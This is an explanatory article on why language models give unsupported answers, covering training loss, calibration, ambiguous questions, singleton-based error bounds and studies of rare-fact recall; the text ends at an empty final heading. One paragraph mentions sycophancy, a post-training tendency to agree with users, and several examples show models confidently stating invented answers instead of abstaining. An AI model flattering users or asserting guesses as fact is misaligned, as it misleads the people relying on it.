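# Why training data and ambiguous prompts lead language models to give unsupported answers

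## What does it mean for a language model to go beyond its evidence?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text and uses them to write, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on very large language models. They seldom get facts wrong when many documents repeat them, such as the capitals of countries, but they also make specific claims that neither their training text nor the user's question justifies. Researchers usually call such claims hallucinations, though they disagree about what the word covers.

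Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that in May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. They told the model to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three were wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives a second example, the question "Who was the president?", whose answer depends entirely on the year. The question also leaves out the country. A model that replies "Abraham Lincoln" names a real president, but nothing in the question shows that the user meant him. Su and Cardie tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, and the models typically answered more than 95% of the time.

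### How a model produces an answer

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The name "DEEPSEEK", for instance, can become the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. Given all the tokens so far, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

p̂(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p̂(w₁) × p̂(w₂ | w₁) × … × p̂(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

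The vertical bar means "given", and the hat marks the model's estimate.

The estimates come from pretraining, the first training stage. Developers run the model over a very large corpus, much of it web text, and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. The quantity they minimise is the cross-entropy:

L(p̂) = average, over the training text x, of −log p̂(x)

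The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. Suppose, as an invented example, that "The president was" occurs ten times in a corpus, seven times before "Lincoln" and three times before "Grant". A model that gives the two names probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss on the name of −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or about 0.61. An even split gives a loss of 0.69. Putting 0.99 on "Lincoln" and 0.01 on "Grant" raises it to about 1.39, because the loss is 4.6 each time "Grant" appears.

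The formula does not account for whether a statement is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, points out that training text is not labelled true or false and only provides examples of fluent language. The formula also does not favour "I don't know", except where people happened to write it.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers, on human judgements about which answers are better, or on rewards for good results. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, describes the aim as helpful behaviour that follows instructions, and warns of a side effect called sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Post-training changes the token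 probabilities, but the model still produces its answer one token at a time.

The next step, called decoding, is to choose a token using those probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the model in the example would always answer "Lincoln". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would give "Grant" about three times in ten. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and lower values make the most probable token more likely. At 0.5, the split of 0.7 and 0.3 becomes roughly 0.84 and 0.16.

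With either method, the user normally sees one answer and no probabilities. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays, each date has less than a 0.3% chance, yet the date it gives looks as definite as one with a 99% chance. Asking again can reveal the difference. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for the target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes names the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. The paper calls wrong answers confabulations when they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts the sampling procedure). Asking again does not catch every error, because a model that learned a common misconception from its training text may repeat it in every sample.

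### Evidence and unsupported answers

A model's evidence for an answer is its training text and the prompt, including any documents supplied with the prompt. An unsupported answer is a specific answer that this evidence does not justify.

An unsupported answer can be true. OpenAI gives the example of a model that has no information about someone's birthday and guesses "September 10", which has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. If the model guessed this way for 3,650 people, about ten of its answers would be correct, with no more evidence behind them than the rest. An answer can also be supported but false, as when every document in the training data repeats the same wrong date and the model gives that date.

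A model can also go well beyond its training text and be justified. The sum 48,213 + 7,096 may appear nowhere in the corpus, but a model can learn the rule of addition from the many other sums there, and that rule gives 55,309. Kalai's birthday can't be worked out from other people's birthdays, however many the corpus contains. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, Nature, 2026) makes this distinction between learnable patterns, such as grammar and spelling, and arbitrary facts. OpenAI's post illustrates it with photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to label millions of them "cat" or "dog", but if the labels are the animals' birthdays, even the best algorithm will make errors. An answer is therefore unsupported when the model extrapolates without a pattern to justify it.

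Many real answers have more support than the birthday but less than the sum. If a corpus describes a woman as born and raised in Naples, she very likely speaks Italian, even if the corpus never mentions it. Whether the evidence supports the claim depends partly on how certain and how specific its wording is. Kalai and his co-authors contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", which needs much less evidence because it is vaguer.

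### What "hallucination" refers to

Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, so a lucky guess does not count as one. Alansari and Luqman's (2025) survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination*, uses a wider definition that includes fluent text that is either inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. In one example, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she "completed the manuscript in 1797". The addition may well be true, but the reference text does not contain it.

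Researchers also sort hallucinations by what they contradict. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the prompt shows only one. They describe extrinsic hallucinations as those that contradict the training data or external reality.

Training data can differ from reality. A model whose corpus ends in 2023 may name as current an official who has since left office. That answer is consistent with the training data but factually wrong. In *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) therefore define extrinsic hallucination solely as inconsistency with the training data and treat factual error separately. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) similarly distinguishes factuality, which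 is judged against an outside source, from hallucination, which is judged against the evidence the model was supposed to use.

A prompt can also conflict with the facts. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the prompt gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998. The answer is correct, but it contradicts the text in the prompt. This is an error if the user wanted a summary of that text, but if the user wanted to know when Google was founded, the best reply would give 1998 and mention the conflict.

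These differences affect what a measured hallucination rate means. Outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training text, so HalluLens takes questions from Wikipedia and assumes that the models trained on it. Many other studies mark answers right or wrong against a reference list. That method misses lucky guesses and treats errors copied from the training text as hallucinations.

### Calibration and abstention

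A model is calibrated when the probabilities it gives its answers match how often those answers are right. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. A model can be calibrated without knowing the answer. If it gives each of 365 possible birthdays an equal probability, it is perfectly calibrated, but any date it picks has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong.

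Minimising cross-entropy pushes a model towards calibration because, as the Lincoln and Grant example shows, the loss rises when the model's probabilities stray from the frequencies in the text. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the pretrained model was well calibrated. Models may lose some of this calibration in post-training, which has other objectives.

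Abstention means declining to give an answer, for instance by saying "I don't know" or by asking for missing information. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a threshold rule. The system gives each candidate answer a confidence score, returns the highest-scoring answer if its score exceeds the threshold, and otherwise abstains. If the scores are calibrated probabilities and the threshold is 0.8, fewer than one in five of the answers the system gives should be wrong, on average.

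How often a model abstains can matter more than how much it gets right. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

The older model, o4-mini, has slightly more correct answers and almost three times as many wrong ones.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

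Cole and colleagues call it epistemic uncertainty when a model lacks the fact that a question asks for, as with Kalai's birthday, and denotational uncertainty when the question doesn't determine which fact the user wants, as with the president. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) treat unclear questions, such as "Who won the championship in 2024?", as a source of aleatoric uncertainty, the general term for variability that more knowledge would not remove.

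An ambiguous prompt has two or more reasonable readings that call for different answers. An underspecified prompt omits information needed to determine the answer, which often makes it ambiguous. Wording alone can also create ambiguity. Su and Cardie cite "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?", which could be a request for a translation or for a cultural symbol. Sometimes a missing detail makes no difference to the answer. Nahum and colleagues note that "What is the tallest building in the world?" leaves open whether to measure to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, but both measurements may lead to the same building.

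Cole and colleagues combine the two uncertainties in one formula:

P(a | q) = Σ P(a | d) × P(d | q), summed over the readings d

Here q is the question, a is an answer, P(d | q) is the probability of each reading d, and P(a | d) is the probability of the answer given that reading. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. Suppose a model has learned both facts and gives the 2016 film a probability of 0.6. Its answer probabilities are then 0.6 for Johansson and 0.4 for Holloway. Now suppose the question specifies the 2016 film, but the model has learned the cast poorly and gives Johansson 0.6 and another actress 0.4. The leading answer has the same probability in both cases. Cole and colleagues, experimenting mainly with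 Google's PaLM model, found that answer probabilities helped somewhat in detecting a missing fact but did not help in detecting an unclear question.

Unclear questions and missing facts need different remedies. If a question is unclear, the model should ask for clarification or abstain, since further training text would not settle which president the user meant. Missing facts can be handled by hedging, searching or using a better model. Some questions need both kinds of remedy. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for and received three different expansions, all wrong. GPT-5 replied that the letters can mean different things depending on context, then offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Either saying "I don't know" or asking for context would have been better.

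Missing knowledge can also hide an ambiguity. A model that has only the 2016 film in its training text will answer "Scarlett Johansson" with high confidence because it has no alternative answer. Tang and colleagues therefore separate world ambiguity, the number of correct answers a question has, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers a model can produce. On AmbigQA, a collection of real search questions with their possible readings, larger models could produce more of the correct answers, but even the strongest could produce far fewer than the full number.

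This causes trouble for attempts to measure the two uncertainties separately. A common method generates several clarified versions of a question, has the model answer each one, and calculates:

uncertainty due to ambiguity = H(all answers) − average H(answers to one clarified version)

H is entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when every answer is the same. For the model that has both Jungle Book films, the result is about 0.67, because its answers split 0.6 to 0.4 overall and do not vary once the film is fixed. A model that answers "Johansson" for both films scores zero, although the question is just as ambiguous. The result can also overstate ambiguity when a model gives different answers to two rewordings with the same meaning. Nahum and colleagues propose counting the distinct readings and ignoring the answers. Across three sets of questions, this raised a standard detection score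 only from 60.85 to 63.34, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, so separating the two kinds of uncertainty remains difficult in practice.

The mathematical theory of hallucination mostly concerns missing facts. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining produces errors even on error-free text, but they define an error using only the prompt and the response. Their definition does not cover their own example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and receives an answer about mobile phones. Only the user's intended meaning would make that answer wrong, and it appears in neither the prompt nor the response.

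## Why does a model trained on error-free text still invent facts?

Web text contains many false statements, and a model can copy them. Kalai and colleagues remove that cause by assuming an error-free training corpus, and still derive a minimum error rate for base models that fit the corpus well. They expect real base models to do worse because real corpora contain errors.

Some models trained on error-free text never make a mistake, such as one that always replies "I don't know" or one that only recites documents from its corpus. But both are bad at predicting new text, and pretraining optimises for prediction. Kalai and colleagues' proof therefore ties the error rate to how closely a model's probabilities match the text.

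### Judging text and writing it

The analysis splits the set of plausible strings, which leaves out gibberish, into valid strings V and errors E. "Einstein's birthday is 14 March" belongs to V, and the same sentence with any other date belongs to E. The error rate, err, is the total probability that the model p̂ gives to strings in E, or the share of its output that is wrong.

Next they define a yes/no problem that they name Is-It-Valid. Half of the test strings come from the training distribution, so they are valid, and half are random picks from E, with every error equally likely. The task is to label each string correctly. A base model can attempt this without further training because it already gives every string a probability. Kalai and colleagues turn it into a classifier with a threshold. The label is "valid" if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of error strings,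 and "error" otherwise. The share of wrong labels is err_iiv, and it limits the model's error rate as a writer:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors. It is small for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of real text above it. If the shares are 60% and 50%, δ is 0.1.

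The inequality follows from counting the classifier's two kinds of mistake. The first is accepting an error. Every string the classifier accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so the fraction of E that it accepts can't exceed the probability that the model generates those same errors. The second is rejecting valid text. The share of real text below the threshold differs by δ from the share of the model's output below it. That low-probability output consists of errors and valid strings, and the valid strings have a total probability of at most |V|/|E| because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Adding the two kinds of mistake gives 2 × err_iiv ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ, which is the inequality rearranged. The 2 appears because valid and erroneous strings each make up half of the test.

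The inequality can be nearly tight. Suppose a model knows nothing about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Every date then falls just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all, including the true one, and err_iiv is 1/2. Because no date is above the threshold, δ is zero. The inequality gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, and the actual rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

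### Why training keeps δ small

For the models that never err, δ is large. Take the one that recites its corpus, and suppose that a fifth of real text lies outside that corpus. All of the model's output is above the threshold, but only four-fifths of real text is, so δ is 0.2. Its classifier rejects the remaining fifth, so 2 × err_iiv is also 0.2. The two terms cancel, giving a minimum error rate of zero, which matches the model's actual error rate.

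Kalai and colleagues argue that cross-entropy training drives models away from this state. They consider multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a factor s, then rescaling all the probabilities to total 1, and show that δ equals the size of the slope of the loss at s = 1. If δ isn't zero, some small change in s lowers the loss, so training has not finished. In the 60% and 50% example, setting s to 2/3 makes the two shares equal and reduces the loss by about 0.02. The model that only recites has infinite loss because it gives zero probability to text that really occurs.

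This is a good reason to expect a small δ, but it doesn't guarantee one for any particular model, because the model must be flexible enough to make the adjustment and training must come close to a minimum. OpenAI's GPT-4 measurements support this expectation only indirectly. Kalai and Vempala (2024) reproduce them in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* and note that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from calibration in their theory, which concerns the statements a model generates. A developer could check δ directly by sampling training text and the model's output and comparing how much of each lies above the threshold.

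### Facts that follow no pattern

The inequality is informative only if err_iiv is known. For arbitrary facts, a developer can estimate the result from counts in the training text. Kalai and colleagues prove this in the supplement to their Nature paper, for an idealised set of questions. Each prompt c has one correct answer, drawn uniformly at random from a list of candidates, independently of all other prompts. Wherever the prompt occurs in the training text, either the correct answer or "I don't know" follows it.

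A prompt is a singleton if it appears exactly once in the training data with a real answer. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N. With at least 99% probability, any learning algorithm produces a model for which

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E_c is the set of wrong answers to prompt c, and "min" selects the prompt with the fewest. The 2 is there because each prompt has two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know". The third term allows for chance in the sample and shrinks as the corpus grows. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%, the terms work out as follows:

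| Training examples | Wrong-answer term | Sample-size term | Minimum error rate, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 1 million | 0.5 points | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 300,000 | 0.5 points | 20.2 points | none |

The theorem is therefore about very large collections of similar facts. The sample-size term is larger than necessary because the proof rounds up to reach a simple formula. Adding the losses from the proof's separate steps instead gives about 3.9 percentage points for one million examples, which would put the minimum near 15.6%.

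The supplement also shows that the lower bound on the error rate can't be much higher. It describes a perfectly calibrated model whose error rate is at most sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N, again with 99% probability. For 100 million birthday examples, this limit is 20.1%.

### What the singletons measure

The calibrated model in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues memorises every answer in its training data, including singletons, the facts that appear exactly once. All of its errors are on people whose birthdays are missing from that data. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that models get singletons wrong, though the preprint's wording can give that impression: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

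The singletons matter because we can use them to estimate how many such people there are. The method goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a corpus contains ten mentions of birthdays: five of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's and one each from two obituaries. Two of the ten mentions are singletons, so we estimate that 20% of further mentions from the same source would concern someone new. To see why, suppose we remove one mention at random. That person will be missing from the other nine only if the mention came from one of the obituaries, which happens two times in ten. Statisticians call the unseen share the missing mass.

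Ten mentions give a very rough estimate, but the error shrinks quickly as the number grows. With 100 million examples, the bounds in the supplement imply that the singleton rate is within about 0.11 percentage points of the missing mass, with 99% probability. The singleton rate is a share of mentions, not of people. In the example, half of the four people are singletons, but the rate is 20% because they account for only two of the ten mentions.

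In the remaining step, the proof can treat an unseen person's birthday as if it were picked at random after training, because the training text has no information about it. Whichever dates the classifier accepts, its expected error rate on that person is then exactly 1/2. Doubling that gives 1 for every unseen person, so 2 × err_iiv is roughly the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

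The phrase "I don't know" prevents few invented facts, because a calibrated base model produces it only as often as it appears in the training text. Obituaries state dates of birth and rarely add that the writer is unsure. A model that matches them will state a guessed date just as regularly for someone whose birthday it hasn't learned.

### The 2024 version, and the facts it leaves out

Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier form of the theorem without prompts or "I don't know" responses. They use the term monofacts for facts that appear exactly once, and their simplest bound, which holds with 99% probability over training sets of n documents, is

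hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × |facts|/|possible hallucinations| − 7/√n

"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" gives, as a typical arbitrary fact, a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A predictive keyboard should be able to predict sentences like this, since people often write them. But a model that generates one will nearly always be inventing the fact. If half of such posts appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model should invent about half of those it writes.

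The theorem does not explain every kind of error. Titles of books and articles tend to appear many times, in reference lists, on authors' pages and in indexes. Their missing mass should therefore be low, so the theorem does not explain why models notoriously invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause. There is also no statistical reason for errors on systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, which follow from a rule.

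The 2025 inequality covers these errors because it applies to any source of misclassification. One source is a model that can't represent the pattern. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so it can't tell "She lost it and was completely out of…" from the same sentence with "He". Kalai and colleagues show that if it must finish with "her mind" or "his mind", it errs at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. They place DeepSeek-V3's miscounting of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in the same category. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Another source is computational difficulty. If no feasible algorithm can decrypt a message, more training text won't enable a model to do it.

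### Testing the prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the monofact rate and measured how often models hallucinated. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The training data were lists of actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year from the film database IMDb. They drew 10,000 examples for each model, repeating facts according to a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, and changed the distribution's shape to vary the share of monofacts. Each model then generated 10,000 new lists, and any list that was not a true fact counted as a hallucination.

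As the monofact rate went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The increase fits the theory, but the hallucination rate was well below the monofact rate. The bound permits that only if miscalibration is large at high monofact rates, and Miao and Kearns did find that miscalibration rose with the monofact rate. They report that the exact relationship varied by model and data type, so they draw only qualitative conclusions.

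They then fine-tuned four transformer models, T5-small, T5-large, GPT2-medium and GPT2-large, on made-up biographies. Each gave a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer, and the monofact rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. At lower rates, the models again hallucinated less and also learned faster.

A second experiment held the monofact rate fixed and increased miscalibration, which should allow fewer hallucinations if the theory is right. Miao and Kearns trained T5-small on data with a monofact rate of 27.65% and repeated 5% of the training examples ten times in the last part of training. The hallucination rate fell by about 40%, while accuracy on prompted questions such as "[Name]'s birthday is" stayed roughly the same. Without the repetition, accuracy would have kept improving slowly and hallucinations would have stayed high.

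Late repetition also helped T5-large, but it increased hallucinations in both GPT2 models. The GPT2 models improved, by 8–10%, only when the repetition came at the start of training. Repeating examples at both stages helped none of the four models. The theory gives only a lower bound on the hallucination rate and doesn't predict any of these differences in timing.

With the number of examples fixed, a higher monofact rate means more unseen facts, but it also means that the model sees each known fact fewer times. The extra errors could come from either. Bigram models can also combine parts of two true records, because they no longer use the film when they generate the genre. The experiments therefore show that the share of facts that appear only once matters in small models under controlled conditions, but not that the errors occur where the proof implies they should. The study is also not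 fully independent of the theory, since the published version acknowledges discussions with Kalai and Vempala and lists reviewers whose initials and affiliations match theirs.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

Few real facts are as patternless as the theorem requires. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, none gave the right one, but the wrong titles all sounded like computer science, and one answer named the correct university, Carnegie Mellon. Patterns reduce errors. For example, if nine in ten people from a town speak one language and the rest speak another, a calibrated model that samples its answers about which language strangers from the town speak will be wrong 18% of the time, compared with 99.7% for birthdays. The theorem also gives no useful lower bound on errors for yes/no questions, because each prompt has a single wrong answer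 and the term 2/min|E_c| equals 2.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, consider the case where some unseen statements are more likely to be true than others. Kalai and Vempala's 2024 proof treats all unseen statements as equally likely, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so a model that goes beyond its training text is almost never right. Uzunoglu and colleagues add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible but doesn't show to be true or false. If a model's frontier statements have an average probability γ of being true, it makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for each falsehood it produces there. It therefore makes as many discoveries as falsehoods when γ is one half, but only one discovery for every nine falsehoods when γ is one tenth.

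Under the assumptions of Uzunoglu and colleagues, the monofact rate sets upper and lower bounds on discoveries, much as it does on hallucinations. In experiments on chemical formulas and DNA sequences, they trained models on data with different monofact rates and counted how often the models produced the exact targets in test sets that postdated their knowledge cutoffs. Higher rates led to more discoveries in both fields and in two families of models. A high monofact rate therefore isn't purely a defect in the data, at least in fields where unseen facts are related to known ones.

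Another assumption is that prompts at test time follow the same distribution as those in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and say that errors may be even more frequent when it fails. Errors may also be less frequent, because the minimum error rate is an average over all prompts, weighted by how often they occur in the training text. If users asked only for Einstein's birthday, a model could always answer correctly, whatever the singleton rate of its corpus. A company therefore can't infer its product's error rate from the corpus unless it also knows what people ask.

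The theorem also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues again expect more hallucinations when there are several. Varied wording also makes a singleton rate hard to measure. "Born on 4 May 1931" and "celebrated her birthday on 4 May" may each appear once, but together they state the same birthday twice, so counting strings would make the rate too high. Kalai and Vempala avoid this problem in theory by counting facts, which is much harder to do for a web corpus. Developers also remove duplicate documents before training, which can change the counts.

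### Is hallucination unavoidable?

Despite their title, Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues go further and describe a system that never hallucinates. It uses a database of questions and answers for facts such as the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Their theorem rules out a model that is both well calibrated and free of errors on arbitrary facts. In their plain-language summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues accept that no model will ever be 100% accurate, since some questions have no available answer, but note that a model can decline to answer those.

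Xu and colleagues (2024) are among those who have argued that language models will inevitably invent facts. Their argument comes from computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute. It conflicts less than it seems to with the view that invention is avoidable, because even if no program can answer every question correctly, a program can still decline the ones it can't answer. The two sides disagree largely about whether declining counts as a failure.

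Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability a model assigns to statements outside its training data. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and true statements are rare, then a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps innovating, and in this setting the model can avoid it only by repeating its training data.

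The result, however, depends on an unusual definition of truth. A statement counts as a fact if the source of the training text could produce it, and as a hallucination otherwise. A correct sum such as 48,213 + 7,096 = 55,309 would count as a hallucination if nobody in that source ever wrote it. The calculator in Kalai's example constantly produces new statements and gets its sums right because arithmetic follows rules. The assumption about unseen statements excludes such rules.

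Research on language generation shows how avoiding errors can mean leaving out valid strings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) imagine a program that sees valid strings from an unknown language, one after another, with no feedback on its mistakes. The program can't always identify the language, according to an older result. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can still reach a point after which every new string it produces is valid, as Das and Srivastava recount. Suppose the strings so far are 4, 8, 16 and 32. The language might be the powers of two from 4 upwards, the multiples of four or all the even numbers. The program can safely produce 64, which is valid in all three cases, but if it produces only powers of two, it will never produce 12, even when 12 is valid.

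Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) study the trade-off between accuracy and breadth. Kalai and colleagues summarise the research as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The question-and-answer database avoids errors by covering very little. It shows that a system can be free of hallucinations, but it doesn't show that a general-purpose assistant could avoid them without refusing many questions that people want answered.

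How much a base model would have to change depends partly on decoding, since the theorems describe a model that samples from its unaltered probabilities. Suppose the training text answers birthday questions 95% of the time and says "I don't know" 5% of the time, and a calibrated model is asked for a stranger's birthday. Each date has a probability of about 0.26%, so "I don't know" is by far the most probable complete answer, but sampling will still produce a date 95% of the time. Greedy decoding would also produce a date if answers begin with the month, because each month has a probability of about 8% as the first word, compared with 5% for "I".

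## How does the rarity of a fact in web text affect the answers?

The theorems about singletons give a minimum error rate for a whole class of facts, such as birthdays. They don't predict how often a model will be right about a fact that appears three or three thousand times in its training text. Researchers have measured this by counting the documents that support each fact and comparing the counts with the accuracy of models' answers.

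### Counting a fact's support

Because a fact can be worded in many ways, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, count pairs of names rather than sentences. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they count the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. A program called an entity linker matches each name in the corpus, the question and the answer to a database entry, so that different names for the same person or place count together. Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

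The count is a rough measure, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying he was born there. Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 quiz questions. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. So if ten documents are counted for a fact, about three of them give the answer.

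Accuracy rises steeply with the number of documents that support the answer. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of the quiz questions correctly when about ten such documents existed, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. The fame of the person or place doesn't explain the difference. When fewer than five documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, accuracy no longer rose with the number of documents that mentioned only one of them.

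Such counts are impossible when the training text is private, so Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used Wikipedia page views as a substitute. Their test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions on 16 kinds of relationship, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Even these scores include guesses, since the models often named the most common answer, such as "red" for a colour, and could infer some nationalities from people's names. For questions about countries, accuracy was high and didn't depend on popularity.

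Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models answered questions about rare facts more accurately, but that accuracy rose slowly with size. By extending this trend, they estimated that BLOOM would need over a quintillion (10¹⁸) parameters to match human accuracy on a set of real search questions. The estimate is very loose, since the paper's introduction gives a quadrillion (10¹⁵) as an example.

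### How far newer models have closed the gap

Those models date from 2022 or earlier, and newer ones recall far more. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) describes asking each new model about Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recalled that the contest existed but invented the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenges.

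Li then tested 201 models on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Across 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the average score. GPT-5.5 scored 67% on the sixth tier, which consists of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly and a model with a trillion parameters did not. On the seventh tier, which Gemini 3.1 Pro also missed, the best models scored 22–28%, and some of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Many questions in that tier ask about computer scientists whose work has 10 to 50 citations.

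Better data and training methods seem to have contributed much less than model size. Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Among models of a given size, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If efficiency at storing facts had improved as fast as efficiency at reasoning, accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 points a month.

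Two features of the test weaken this conclusion. Li assigned questions to tiers by which of six increasingly large models could answer them, and dropped questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. This builds some of the size effect into the test. The test also scores a refusal as a wrong answer. Claude Opus's score fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8, which Li attributes mostly to more frequent refusals. If newer open models also refuse more often, the comparison over time would understate their progress.

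In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish storing a fact from recalling it. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the text leading up to the fact, typically about 100 words. They count a fact as stored if the model can then complete the sentence, or answer a question about it, in more than half of its attempts. They count it as recalled if the model also answers four questions without that text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly.

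Rare and common facts differed mostly in recall. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with its results on facts from the most visited fifth. "Thinking" means the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers.

| | Least visited pages | Most visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled without thinking, of those stored | 63.3% | 84.6% |
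| Recalled with thinking, of those stored | 83.4% | 95.9% |

A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds at either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answers all four questions correctly, which widens the gap between storage and recall. This difference doesn't explain why models do worse on rare facts than on common ones, since the same standards apply to both. Partial answers and refusals made up fewer than 5% of responses, so nearly all the failures were specific wrong answers. In many of these cases the training text supported a correct answer, which it doesn't for the birthday of someone it never mentions.

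Calderon and colleagues find that models store nearly all the facts tested, while Li finds large gaps, but the two studies tested different facts. Even the subject of a rarely visited Wikipedia page is prominent compared with a researcher whose papers have 20 citations. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that studies of rare knowledge often use incompatible definitions. The gap has therefore narrowed greatly for encyclopedia facts, but the largest models still fail on more obscure ones.

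### What the counts cannot show

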